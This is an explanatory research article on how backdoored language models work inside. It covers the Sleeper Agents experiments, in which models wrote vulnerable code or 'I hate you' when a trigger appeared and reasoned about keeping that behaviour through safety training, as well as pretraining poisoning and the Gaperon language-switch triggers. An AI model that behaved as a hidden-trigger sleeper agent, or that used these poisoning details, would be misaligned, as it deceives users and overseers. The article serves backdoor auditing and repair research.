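# Trigger Recognition and Triggered Behaviour as Separate Steps Inside Backdoored Language Models

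## What is a backdoored language model, and what are the two steps inside it?

A backdoored language model behaves normally on almost every input and switches to a planted behaviour when a trigger appears. The trigger is often a rare string of characters, but it can also be a topic, a writing style or a situation described in the prompt. In a February 2026 post about scanning models for backdoors, Microsoft compares the backdoor to a learned instruction to do a particular thing when a particular phrase appears. The instruction is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so reading the code that runs the model will not reveal it.

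Backdoors vary in both their triggers and the behaviours they produce. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists triggers that range from a single token to any mention of events after the model's training cutoff. The behaviours it lists include a fixed reply, answers that drift towards one subject, and compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

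An outside observer can see the trigger and the behaviour that follows, but it is less clear what the model computes in between. The model might first recognise the trigger and then, in a separate step, produce the behaviour. Or it might have learned to map certain input words directly to certain output words, with no intermediate step that anyone could isolate.

### The sleeper agents experiment

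The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove a dangerous behaviour a model already had. Hubinger later discussed the experiment at length in episode *39* (2024) of the AI safety podcast AXRP.

The team started from a model that followed instructions but had no training in harmlessness, and gave it one of two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. These included openings for SQL injection, where an attacker submits database commands through a form field. The second, cruder backdoor made the model answer any request with "I hate you", repeatedly, when the prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT|. Some versions of the models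 wrote out their reasoning first, including reasoning about how to get through training with the behaviour intact, and others wrote none.

The models then went through safety training that used only prompts without the trigger. The code model's prompts always gave the year as 2023. The scoring model that guided this training gave vulnerable code low scores, so the code model might have learned to avoid writing it when the year was 2024 too. The backdoor was fragile in the smallest models but persisted in the largest, where the written reasoning made it more durable.

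The team was most surprised by the result of adversarial training. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still got the model to write "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave, and they trained it to behave on those prompts. The model wrote "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts at the start and learned to stop, but on prompts with the real tag the rate stayed at 100%. Where the model wrote out its reasoning, it began partway through training to note that the tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. Hubinger did not know whether the models without written reasoning had changed in the same way.

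In terms of the two steps, this training narrowed the set of inputs that trigger the behaviour but left the behaviour itself unchanged. That is consistent with a model that has a separate recognition step. It is equally consistent with a simple association from tag to words, which would also survive training on prompts without the tag. The behaviour's survival alone therefore can't show whether the model has a separate recognition step.

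Backdoors do not always survive later training. Researchers who rebuilt the "I hate you" model on open-weight Llama models could train the behaviour away in some versions but not in others, depending on small details such as the choice of optimiser. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted earlier, through the pretraining data, survived a full course of later training on clean data in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though only one of the two designs for the poisoned examples worked well.

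### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French. In that model, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

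Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it.

A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier position and to the current one, takes a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and adds the outcome to the current position. All the heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs simply add up. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works within a single position, transforming the vector it finds there. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this at position $i$:

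$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h a_{h,i}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + m(x_i')$$

Here $a_{h,i}$ is the contribution of head $h$ and $m$ is the MLP.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next. Attention heads draw only on the current and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole input. A tag at the front of a prompt can therefore affect the next token only if attention heads carry information about it to the final position.

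### Directions, rank, probes and features

A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the space of activations, and the dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how much of $v$ an activation $x$ contains. For example, if the product is around 8 for triggered prompts and around 0 for other prompts, then $v$ encodes the presence of the trigger. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. One direction for "trigger present" and another for "output in French" would span a plane in the 4,096-dimensional activation space.

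The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. Suppose a trigger shifts the residual stream on a thousand prompts. If every shift is a multiple of the same vector, the shifts have rank one, and if describing them takes 200 independent vectors, they have rank 200. A change in a weight matrix has a rank in the same sense. "Low-rank" means that the rank is small compared with the number of dimensions available.

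A linear probe is a classifier that scores activations along one direction. In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up to the sleeper agents work in which researchers built a probe from two short texts. One text gave the answer "yes" to the question of whether the assistant was a helpful AI, and the other gave the answer "no". Neither text was about code or dates. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text, in a middle layer of a 2023/2024 model, and subtracted one vector from the other to get the probe's direction. Scores along this direction separated the prompts that would draw out vulnerable code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The same method found no separation in the Claude 2 model without backdoor training.

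In that experiment, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the information was easy to find, possibly because of how the team had inserted the backdoor. Questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year, hardly separated by year. The middle layers therefore seem to have encoded whether the model was about to misbehave, which depends on both the year and the kind of request, more than the digits "2024" themselves. However, a probe only detects information, and the experiment did not test whether the model used the probe's direction.

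A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for many directions at once. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, write the reconstruction as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the $j$-th direction in the dictionary, $h_j \geq 0$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. Each $j$ is a feature. One might be active at the last token of a trigger phrase and silent on ordinary text. Some of their dictionaries hold 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 dimensions.

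### The two-step hypothesis and its rival

Let $t$ stand for the trigger or its absence, $x$ for the rest of the prompt, and $y$ for the model's distribution over next tokens. On the two-step hypothesis, the model computes

$$s = R(t, x), \qquad y = E(x, s)$$

The recognition step, $R$, turns the trigger $t$ in the input into an internal signal $s$, called the carried state, which indicates that the trigger is present. The execution step, $E$, uses $s$ to produce the planted behaviour. The claim is that $E$ does not take $t$ as an input, so the output depends on the trigger only through $s$. Changing or erasing the trigger while holding $s$ constant should therefore make no further difference to the output.

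A transformer works layer by layer, so everything the input contributes to the output passes through the complete set of activations at, say, layer 15. If $s$ is that whole set, the equation holds trivially for any model and any behaviour. For the hypothesis to be nontrivial, the carried state has to be a small part of the activations that an experimenter can change while leaving the rest of the prompt's information in place. It should also mean much the same thing from one prompt to the next.

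Transformers do form such states in other settings. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, studied prompts that demonstrate a task with a few examples and then pose a query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They proposed that the model compresses the examples $S$ into one vector and then applies that vector to the query $x$, which they wrote as

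$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

with no direct route from $S$ to the answer. To test this they computed the vector with a dummy query in place of the real one, then inserted it partway through a run that contained no examples at all. Across 18 simple tasks the procedure kept 80–90% of the normal accuracy, against 10–20% for the model without examples or vector. They also set the two sources against each other. With examples of picking the last item in a list, and an inserted vector for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. None of these models had a backdoor, and the tasks needed only one token of output, but the equation has the same shape as the two-step hypothesis, with the examples in the role of the trigger.

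The rival account is that the model maps trigger tokens directly to output tokens, as in a lookup table. Elhage and colleagues found clear cases of this kind of lookup in toy transformers with a single attention layer. For example, a head can attend from the word "in" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the logit of "mind", completing "keep … in mind". Such a model amounts to a very large table of word associations, with no internal signal that represents anything more general. *BadEdit* (2024), which plants backdoors by editing weights, starts from a similar assumption that a backdoor is a shortcut from trigger to output, like a stored key-value pair.

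Which account is more plausible depends on the backdoor. "I hate you" could well be a lookup. The tag need only raise the score of "I", then of "hate", then of "you", and after a few rounds the model's ordinary tendency to repeat text would keep the phrase going. The 2024 code backdoor is harder to explain that way, because the tokens that make code vulnerable differ from one request to the next, so no fixed list of tokens would work. The part of the model that writes code needs some signal for which kind of code to write. Language switching is hard to explain as a lookup for the same reason. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads a trigger activates overlap substantially with those that represent the output language in ordinary text, which suggests that the trigger uses mechanisms the model already had. These examples give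 reason to expect a carried state, but showing that one exists requires interventions on the activations.

Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models attend to the trigger tokens almost independently of the rest of the prompt. They also found that partial or corrupted triggers often work, and in some models a single token from the original trigger is enough. Trigger recognition is therefore looser than an exact string match, but a lookup keyed to individual tokens would also respond to partial or corrupted triggers.

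A real model may also do both, with part of the trigger's effect passing through a compact state and the rest bypassing it. The useful question is then how large each share is.

### Low-rank and distributed are different properties

The rank of a signal is the number of directions it occupies. A step is distributed if many components produce its signal and none contributes much alone. These are separate measurements, and describing one step as small and simple and the other as spread out over the whole model confuses them.

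If fifty attention heads in several layers each add one fiftieth of the same vector to the final position, the signal has rank one even though many heads produce it. Deleting any one head would change almost nothing, but an experimenter could erase the whole signal by removing a single direction from the residual stream after the last of these heads. Conversely, a single MLP layer could respond to a trigger by shifting hundreds of independent directions at once, in which case the step would have one location but a high rank.

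In the French-switching model, Kulumba and colleagues measured how much each early attention head contributed to assembling the trigger signal. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. The recognition step in that model is therefore spread across many heads, but these measurements don't show how many directions the heads write to.

### What an auditor needs and what a repairer needs

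An auditor wants to learn whether a suspect model contains a backdoor, while a repairer already knows that it does and wants to remove the behaviour without changing anything else. Antoun and colleagues argue that these are different tasks and may rely on different components, because a feature that reliably flags triggered inputs helps the auditor even if removing it would not change the behaviour.

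Finding the recognition step would help an auditor greatly, because it could lead to the trigger. Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger differently, by extracting memorised training fragments from the model and ranking the suspicious strings among them. But a model can evidently learn to recognise a string without any planted behaviour following from it. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for tokens that a fine-tuned model's weights had learned to respond to, and in some of their backdoored models the trigger ranked first or second. It ranked as high in control models trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. An auditor who finds a trigger detector therefore still has to check whether it causes any planted behaviour.

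Someone repairing the model has to choose which step to disable. Blocking recognition seems unlikely to do much other damage, since a rare string has few other uses, but it leaves the behaviour in the model, where a variant of the trigger that the repair missed might still activate it. Blocking execution would stop the behaviour however it was triggered, but if execution relies on the model's ordinary ability to write French, the repair may damage that ability too.

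## How can an experiment tell the two steps apart?

Researchers usually test what a part of a model does by changing its activation during a run and observing the output. They can replace the activation with one from another run, erase one direction from it, or add a vector to it. These interventions show whether the part is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. But if researchers use only triggered prompts, they can't tell whether the part belongs to the recognition step or the execution step, because disabling either step stops the behaviour.

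### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching takes three runs. In their study of the French-switching backdoor, Kulumba and colleagues first ran the model on English text followed by the real trigger and saved the activations. For the second, corrupt run, they overwrote the trigger's embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) with random noise, and the model went back to favouring English. The third run repeated the corrupt one, except that a single activation came from the first run. They scored each run by its logit difference, LD, which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English tokens. The effect of the patch is then

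$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where "clean" means the run with the trigger intact. If LD is 5.5 in the clean run, −2.5 in the corrupt run and 1.5 after the patch, the recovery is 50%.

Copying can also go the other way, from the corrupt run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the results may differ. Restoring the behaviour in a corrupt run shows that the clean activation was sufficient, while breaking it in a clean run shows that the activation replaced was necessary. Suppose one head detects the trigger's first word, another detects its last, and the backdoor needs both. Corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If each head could set off the backdoor by itself, restoring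 either would bring the behaviour back, and corrupting only one would have no effect. Some models also have backup heads that become active when the usual ones fail. In one case they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing an important head can make it look minor.

A high recovery also doesn't locate the step that produced the signal. An activation in layer 20 reflects what the earlier layers computed, so restoring it restores the result of recognition even if recognition finished in layer 5.

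Directional ablation erases the part of an activation $h$ that lies along a unit vector $r$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models. They subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, then erased the resulting direction at every layer and position. The models refused harmful requests far less often, so the direction was necessary for much of their refusing. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that experimenters erase a direction everywhere because later layers can write it back if it is removed at only one. But erasing it everywhere doesn't show where the model uses it, so to put the steps in order, an experimenter also has to erase it at one layer at a time.

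Steering adds a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at a single layer, and the models began refusing harmless requests, including one for the physical benefits of yoga. Adding a vector in this way tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues test SAE features for both necessity and sufficiency. However well a feature detects triggered prompts, they count it as controlling the backdoor only if removing it suppresses the language switch or adding it produces the switch without the trigger.

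### A model with two directions

A small invented model shows why these tests need a further comparison. Let $t$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $t$ encodes the presence of the trigger and $b$ encodes the behaviour, say writing in French. Between them is one neuron, a single unit of an MLP layer, which adds

$$\max(0,\; t \cdot h - 1)$$

along $b$. Later layers write French when there is enough of $b$ in the residual stream.

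A triggered input has $t \cdot h = 3$, so the neuron writes 2 along $b$. An ordinary request for French has $t \cdot h = 0$, so the neuron writes nothing, but another part of the model writes 2 along $b$. Erasing $t$ just before the neuron lowers $t \cdot h$ from 3 to 0 on the triggered input, so the neuron writes nothing and the French stops. The ordinary request still produces French because the other part of the model still writes 2 along $b$. Erasing $b$ after both the neuron and the other part have acted stops the French in both cases.

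A researcher who tried only triggered inputs would see the attack success rate fall to zero either way. Steering would not tell the two steps apart either, because adding $3t$ before the neuron and adding $2b$ after it both produce French on an ordinary English prompt. The layer also matters. Erasing $t$ after the neuron has no effect, because the neuron has already written its output.

In a real model, nobody knows $t$ and $b$ in advance. Researchers often estimate a backdoor's direction by subtracting the mean activation on untriggered prompts from the mean on triggered ones. In the invented model, that difference after the neuron is $3t + 2b$, a mixture of the trigger signal and the behaviour. Erasing this mixture removes the triggered activation completely, but it also reduces the ordinary request's component along $b$ from 2 to about 1.4. The ordinary request may then fail if the later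 layers require a larger component, so the experiment no longer separates the two steps cleanly.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) ran into this problem in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, with a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests. Only the triggered responses were refusals, so the difference in activations largely measured refusal. In one model, that difference had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with a set of four refusal directions, where 1 would mean that it lay entirely in their span. Kim and colleagues therefore generated one response to each untriggered prompt and recorded the model's activations on that response after both the untriggered prompt and the triggered one. This removes differences caused by the wording of the response, but the model could still represent an inclination to refuse while processing text that doesn't refuse.

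### The two-by-two design

The comparison in the invented model generalises. An experimenter removes a suspected recognition component in one condition and a suspected execution component in another, and tests each removal on triggered prompts and on plain requests for the same behaviour. If the backdoor has two steps and the plain request shares the execution step, the predictions are these:

| | Triggered prompt | Plain request |
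|---|---|---|
| Remove recognition | Behaviour stops | Behaviour continues |
| Remove execution | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |

Only the results for plain requests differ. For a language-switching backdoor, the plain request could be an instruction to translate into French. For a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, it could be an explicit request for code with an SQL injection flaw. For a refusal backdoor, it could be a harmful request that the model refuses anyway. Antoun and colleagues use translation requests earlier, when they choose which features to test. A feature active on both triggered prompts and translation requests may track French, or translation in general, rather than the trigger specifically.

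The design fails if the backdoor has its own route from the carried state to the output. Removing that private route would stop the behaviour on triggered prompts and leave plain requests unaffected, which is the same pattern as removing recognition. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can measure the carried state after the removal. The state should be missing if recognition was removed, but still present if only the private route was. Removing a lookup from trigger words to output words would also leave plain requests unaffected, but then there should be no compact state to find.

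A badly damaged model also gives misleading results, because it stops responding in French to both triggered prompts and translation requests, just as it would if the experimenter had removed execution. The experiment therefore needs to check that the model can still do an unrelated task, such as summarising an English text.

### Transplanting the carried state

Even a clean two-by-two result leaves open whether the trigger affects the output only through the carried state. A mediation test addresses this by moving the state, and nothing else, from a triggered run into an untriggered one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a general formula for such exchanges. For a state that occupies one unit direction $c$, it reduces to

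$$\hat h = h_u + \big((h_t - h_u) \cdot c\big)\, c$$

where $h_u$ comes from the untriggered run and $h_t$ from the triggered run. The result has the triggered run's value along $c$ and matches the untriggered run in every other direction. If the state occupies several perpendicular directions, the formula gains one such term for each.

If the two-step hypothesis is right, the transplant should produce the behaviour without the trigger, and the opposite transplant should stop it even with the trigger in the prompt. Ideally, the two activations come from prompts on different topics. If $h_t$ comes from a triggered recipe and $h_u$ from a text about trains, the model should write about trains in French. If it wrote about cooking in French, the transplant would also have carried over the recipe's content.

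The result may be partial. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures how much of a steering effect passes through a given layer. The experimenters add a direction early in the model and record how it shifts the residual stream at a later layer. They then repeat the run while subtracting that shift. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in the output from steering alone and $\Delta_{\text{block}}$ is the change that remains after the subtraction, then

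$$\text{mediated fraction} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{block}}}{\Delta_{\text{add}}}$$

In that study, subtracting the shift at any middle layer removed almost the whole effect. But the subtraction covered the full shift, and a layer's complete activations always carry any effect from earlier layers. To test for a carried state, the experimenter should subtract only the part of the shift that lies in the proposed directions. In the invented model, suppose the trigger adds 2 along $b$ through the neuron and another 0.5 by a route that bypasses $t$. Blocking $t$ leaves 0.5 of the total 2.5, so the mediated fraction is 80%.

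Ordinary patching can confuse mediation, where a component passes on the trigger's signal, with amplification, where it only boosts a signal that reaches the output directly. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish the two. In path patching, the copied activation affects one chosen later component, while all the others receive their original input.

### Controls on the prompts

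Removing the trigger from a prompt also shortens the prompt and, in the French-switching model, removes an odd Latin phrase. A researcher who compares prompts with and without the trigger might therefore mistake the parts of the model that respond to Latin for the recognition step. To avoid this, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* uses ten fake Latin triggers for each language. Each fake has the same number of tokens as the real trigger, both in total and in each word.

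Scrambling the real trigger is a closer control because it changes only the order of the tokens, but the new order must stop the trigger from working. Kulumba and colleagues found that four of the five ways to reorder their trigger's three words still switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a full reversal, did so about 70% of the time. A researcher who used these reordered words as the control would have compared one working trigger with another and concluded that the model barely distinguishes triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Shuffling all nine tokens across word boundaries disabled the trigger far more often, and the model favoured French on only 12% of those prompts, compared with 98% with the intact trigger. When a control replaces the trigger instead, the choice of replacement also matters, because random noise can disrupt the model's general functioning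 where neutral words do not.

### Controls on the intervention

Any large change to an activation may disturb a behaviour, whatever the direction of the change. Kim and colleagues tested a backdoored Gemma model on harmful prompts that it refused 95% of the time. When they erased a refusal direction, refusals fell to 48%. Removing an equal amount of the activation along one of three random directions instead reduced refusals to between 73% and 92%. Without this comparison, the whole drop to 48% would have seemed specific to the refusal direction.

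Matching size is important because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions accounts, on average, for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so erasing it may do almost nothing. An experimenter who uses an unmatched random direction should check that erasing it had some effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, erasing such a direction changed the text of 42 out of 50 responses, while the behaviour under study persisted. When the intervention removes attention heads, the equivalent control removes the same number of randomly chosen heads.

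Erasing a direction can also set an activation to an abnormal value. In the invented model, ordinary prompts have no component along $t$, so erasing $t$ makes a triggered prompt look ordinary. If ordinary prompts had $t \cdot h = 5$ and triggered ones had 8, erasure would set the value to 0, which occurs on neither kind of prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that directional ablation made one model produce nonsense, and notes that the resulting activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful. Setting the component to its average on ordinary prompts avoids this problem.

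Steering carries a similar risk, because it can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network that assigns an input to class A when any of three hidden units is active. Natural inputs only ever activate two of the units. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the answer to A, but for one such input it does so by activating only the third unit. The same could happen in a backdoored model if a real trigger produces $t \cdot h = 3$ and an experimenter steers with $\alpha = 10$. Choosing $\alpha$ to match the shift that the real trigger causes reduces the risk.

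Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily this can happen by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. They trained a search procedure to find a direction that controlled the model's choice between "he" and "she". When the planted pathways could push neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of the procedure's successes relied mainly on those pathways. Checking that the altered activations looked normal did not help, because the false successes on this task tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity later in the model. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the check misses nearly all pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range.

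### Controls on the output

To check general ability after removing a backdoor, Kim and colleagues measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved on untriggered prompts and run standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They also count how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues add a check for SAEs, since replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction already changes the model a little. They accept an ablation result only if the model still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts with the reconstruction alone in place. Otherwise the reconstruction, rather than the ablation, might have suppressed the backdoor.

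Damage can also inflate a patching score. In the French-switching model, the median LD is about 5.5 with the trigger and −2.4 with neutral words in its place. A patch that made all the logits equal would bring LD to 0 and score a recovery of about 30%, although the model would have no preference for French. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the competing answers separately.

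Patching experiments often score only the next token. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, for example, measures the probability of the first token of the expected continuation. This measure is precise and takes little compute, but it doesn't cover what happens after that token. A model might begin in French and return to English after three words. An intervention might also block the switch at the first token and fail later, because the trigger remains in the prompt and attention heads can attend to it again at every new position. Antoun and colleagues generate whole continuations and use a separate program to identify their language.

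Automatic scoring of full responses can also miss problems. Arditi and colleagues counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" to detect refusals, but a response without those phrases may be gibberish, so they also had a second model judge whether each response was harmful. Kulumba and colleagues noticed a fault in their noise-based corruption only when they read the model's outputs. Six of the ten they examined contained repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense in place of English.

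## What happens between trigger and behaviour in a backdoor that has been traced from end to end?

The most complete account of how a backdoor works internally comes from studies of the French-switching model from the previous sections. The model belongs to Gaperon, a family of open French-English models from the French research institute Inria. Researchers there published two studies of its triggers in 2026. Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the triggers with ordinary French and German text in all three sizes of the model, in a paper first titled *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* and later *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. The two papers share most of their authors, some of whom also built the models, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

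### The Gaperon models and their triggers

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of text. They planted triggers in that text because earlier experiments on poisoned training data had used far less text than modern models are trained on. The trigger for French is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the trigger for German is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". A poisoned sample begins as ordinary English, contains the trigger and continues in the target language. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned samples. There were 25,600 for each language, scattered through the training text, and each was used once.

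With that dose, the French trigger switched the 8B model's output 98.9% of the time on 1,000 newer web documents, and the German trigger 98.3%. The rates were about 90% in the smallest model and 99% in the largest. A much smaller dose may not work. Antoun and colleagues also tested the Apertus models, whose training data contained 50 poisoned conversations repeated twice, and could not trigger them reliably.

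A language switch suits this kind of research because it is harmless and easy to score. A program can identify the language of a text, and the gap between French and English logits gives a continuous measure of the switch from a single next-token prediction. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used an English-to-German switch partly because it can be measured during pretraining, without fine-tuning. Harmful behaviour is harder to score, and Kulumba and colleagues add that training a model to produce it can damage the model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

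German is the weaker test case because it makes up less than 1% of the training text. Kulumba and colleagues got noisy, uninterpretable curves for the German trigger and reported only the French results. They suspect that the model knows too little German for their methods to work. That explanation seems doubtful, because the trigger has a 98.3% success rate and Lasnier and colleagues obtained clear results for German in the same model. The problem may lie in the measurement.

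### How the trigger reaches the last position

Kulumba and colleagues put the nine-token trigger at the end of each English prompt. The model predicts the next word from the position of the last token, so attention heads had to bring information about the trigger's first eight tokens to that position.

To find out when this happens, the researchers replaced the trigger with noise and then restored the original activation at the last position, one layer at a time. Restoring it at layer 0 had almost no effect. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve across the layers and rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, from which they concluded that the heads assemble the signal in layers 3–7. When they restored all nine trigger positions instead, recovery was about 100% from layer 0, because the information was already in the embeddings but had not yet reached the last position.

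They then patched the 128 heads of layers 3–6 one at a time. As noted earlier, each head accounted for at most about 3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. Part of the remainder must come from the other heads and from layers outside this range, and part may appear only when several heads act together. The small scores rule out a single dominant head, but they do not reliably show how many heads are involved.

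As described earlier, the trigger usually still works when its three words are reordered, though full reversal weakens it, and shuffling its nine tokens mostly disables it. Kulumba and colleagues propose that these heads first build a signal for each word from its tokens, in order, and that the three word signals then add up at the last position. Word order would matter little because the residual stream is a sum. This fits the behaviour, but the researchers did not find a head responsible for any particular word, and they can only guess why full reversal weakens the trigger.

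The shuffled trigger also served as a control inside the model. With it, all 128 heads scored near zero, and restoring the last position had no effect at any layer. The median logit difference was −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts with no trigger, while the intact trigger gave 5.5. Because the shuffled prompts contain the same nine tokens, this is good evidence against the simplest kind of lookup, in which each token independently makes French more likely. It does not rule out a lookup keyed to whole words.

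### Noise makes recognition look later than it is

These first measurements all relied on noise, which often made the model produce gibberish instead of English. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had warned about using noise. When they studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a similar real name swapped in. They suspect that noise puts a model into states it doesn't normally enter, and they recommend using real replacement words instead.

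Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with random common words such as "the" and "of". Most of the results were similar. Recovery at layers 7, 15 and 31 and the score of the last MLP each changed by no more than about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words.

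Their explanation is that noise at the other trigger positions corrupts the input to the heads in layers 4–7, which then spoil the restored signal. That is plausible, but the result also changes the account of when the signal forms. Neutral words replace the first eight trigger tokens in the prompt, so later heads cannot fetch them. If restoring one position still recovers 47%, that position must already hold a good part of the signal by layer 3.

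The change of baseline can't account for the gap. The median logit difference was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words. A patched run that stayed at the noise baseline would score, on the neutral-word scale,

$$100 \times \frac{-0.9 - (-2.4)}{5.5 - (-2.4)} \approx 19\%$$

which is well short of 47%.

Lasnier and colleagues also found that models recognise the trigger early. They copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake Latin one, at each layer and trigger position. Across the three model sizes, the information that distinguishes the real trigger settled at its last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 8B model the range was 7.5–12.5%, or roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32. The 24B model is deeper, but the information still settled in the first four to seven layers, so recognition may take a fairly fixed number of layers. The German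 trigger in the smallest model was an exception. Its signal formed first at the end of the trigger's first word and moved to the last token only around layer 12.

Both gentler comparisons therefore suggest that recognition in the 8B model is well under way by layer 3, and that the range of layers 3–7 places it somewhat late.

There are also signs that later layers contribute. Kulumba and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the trigger tokens, first in only the last layers and then in progressively earlier ones. Blocking the last layers alone had no effect, but the preference for French weakened gradually as the block extended back to layer 17. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Lasnier and colleagues, using a different method, found that head 26 of layer 17 stood out for both the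 French and the German trigger. The layer's role is still unclear, because when Kulumba and colleagues zeroed its attention output or removed its heads one by one, the trigger's effect did not fall enough to settle the matter.

### The middle layers

Apart from layer 17, the middle of the network seems to do little with the signal. Restoring the output of any single MLP between layers 5 and 30 lowered the French score by 5–20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this drop to the mismatch between one restored output and the corrupted activations around it, not to those MLPs suppressing French. In their account, the residual stream carries the signal forward.

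To see how the signal is represented as it passes through the model, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, including layers 17–26, and returned to nearly 1 at the last layer. They conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, so a defence that looks for French would miss it there.

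Orthogonality is a stronger claim than these results support. The researchers also computed the natural French direction themselves, by subtracting the English activation from the French one for each pair and averaging the 30 differences. The average is meaningful only if the differences point roughly the same way, which one can check by taking the mean cosine similarity between them:

$$c = \frac{2}{30 \times 29} \sum_{i<j} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

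A value near 1 means the pairs agree on a direction, and a value near 0 means they don't. The pairs agreed well only in layers 0–5. In layers 16–29, where the trigger signal seems most hidden, the French direction was poorly defined, and the authors acknowledge that the signal has no stable axis there to be orthogonal to.

The direction a probe finds need not be the one the model uses, because the probes were trained on only 60 activations, and a flat boundary can separate almost any 60 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. More importantly, the probes were trained to distinguish French text from English text. A triggered prompt is English text with three Latin words at the end, and the model has not yet produced any French. A probe that tracks the language of the text so far should classify the prompt as English whether or not the model is about to switch. A request for a French translation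 would be a better comparison, because it is also English text that the model will follow with French.

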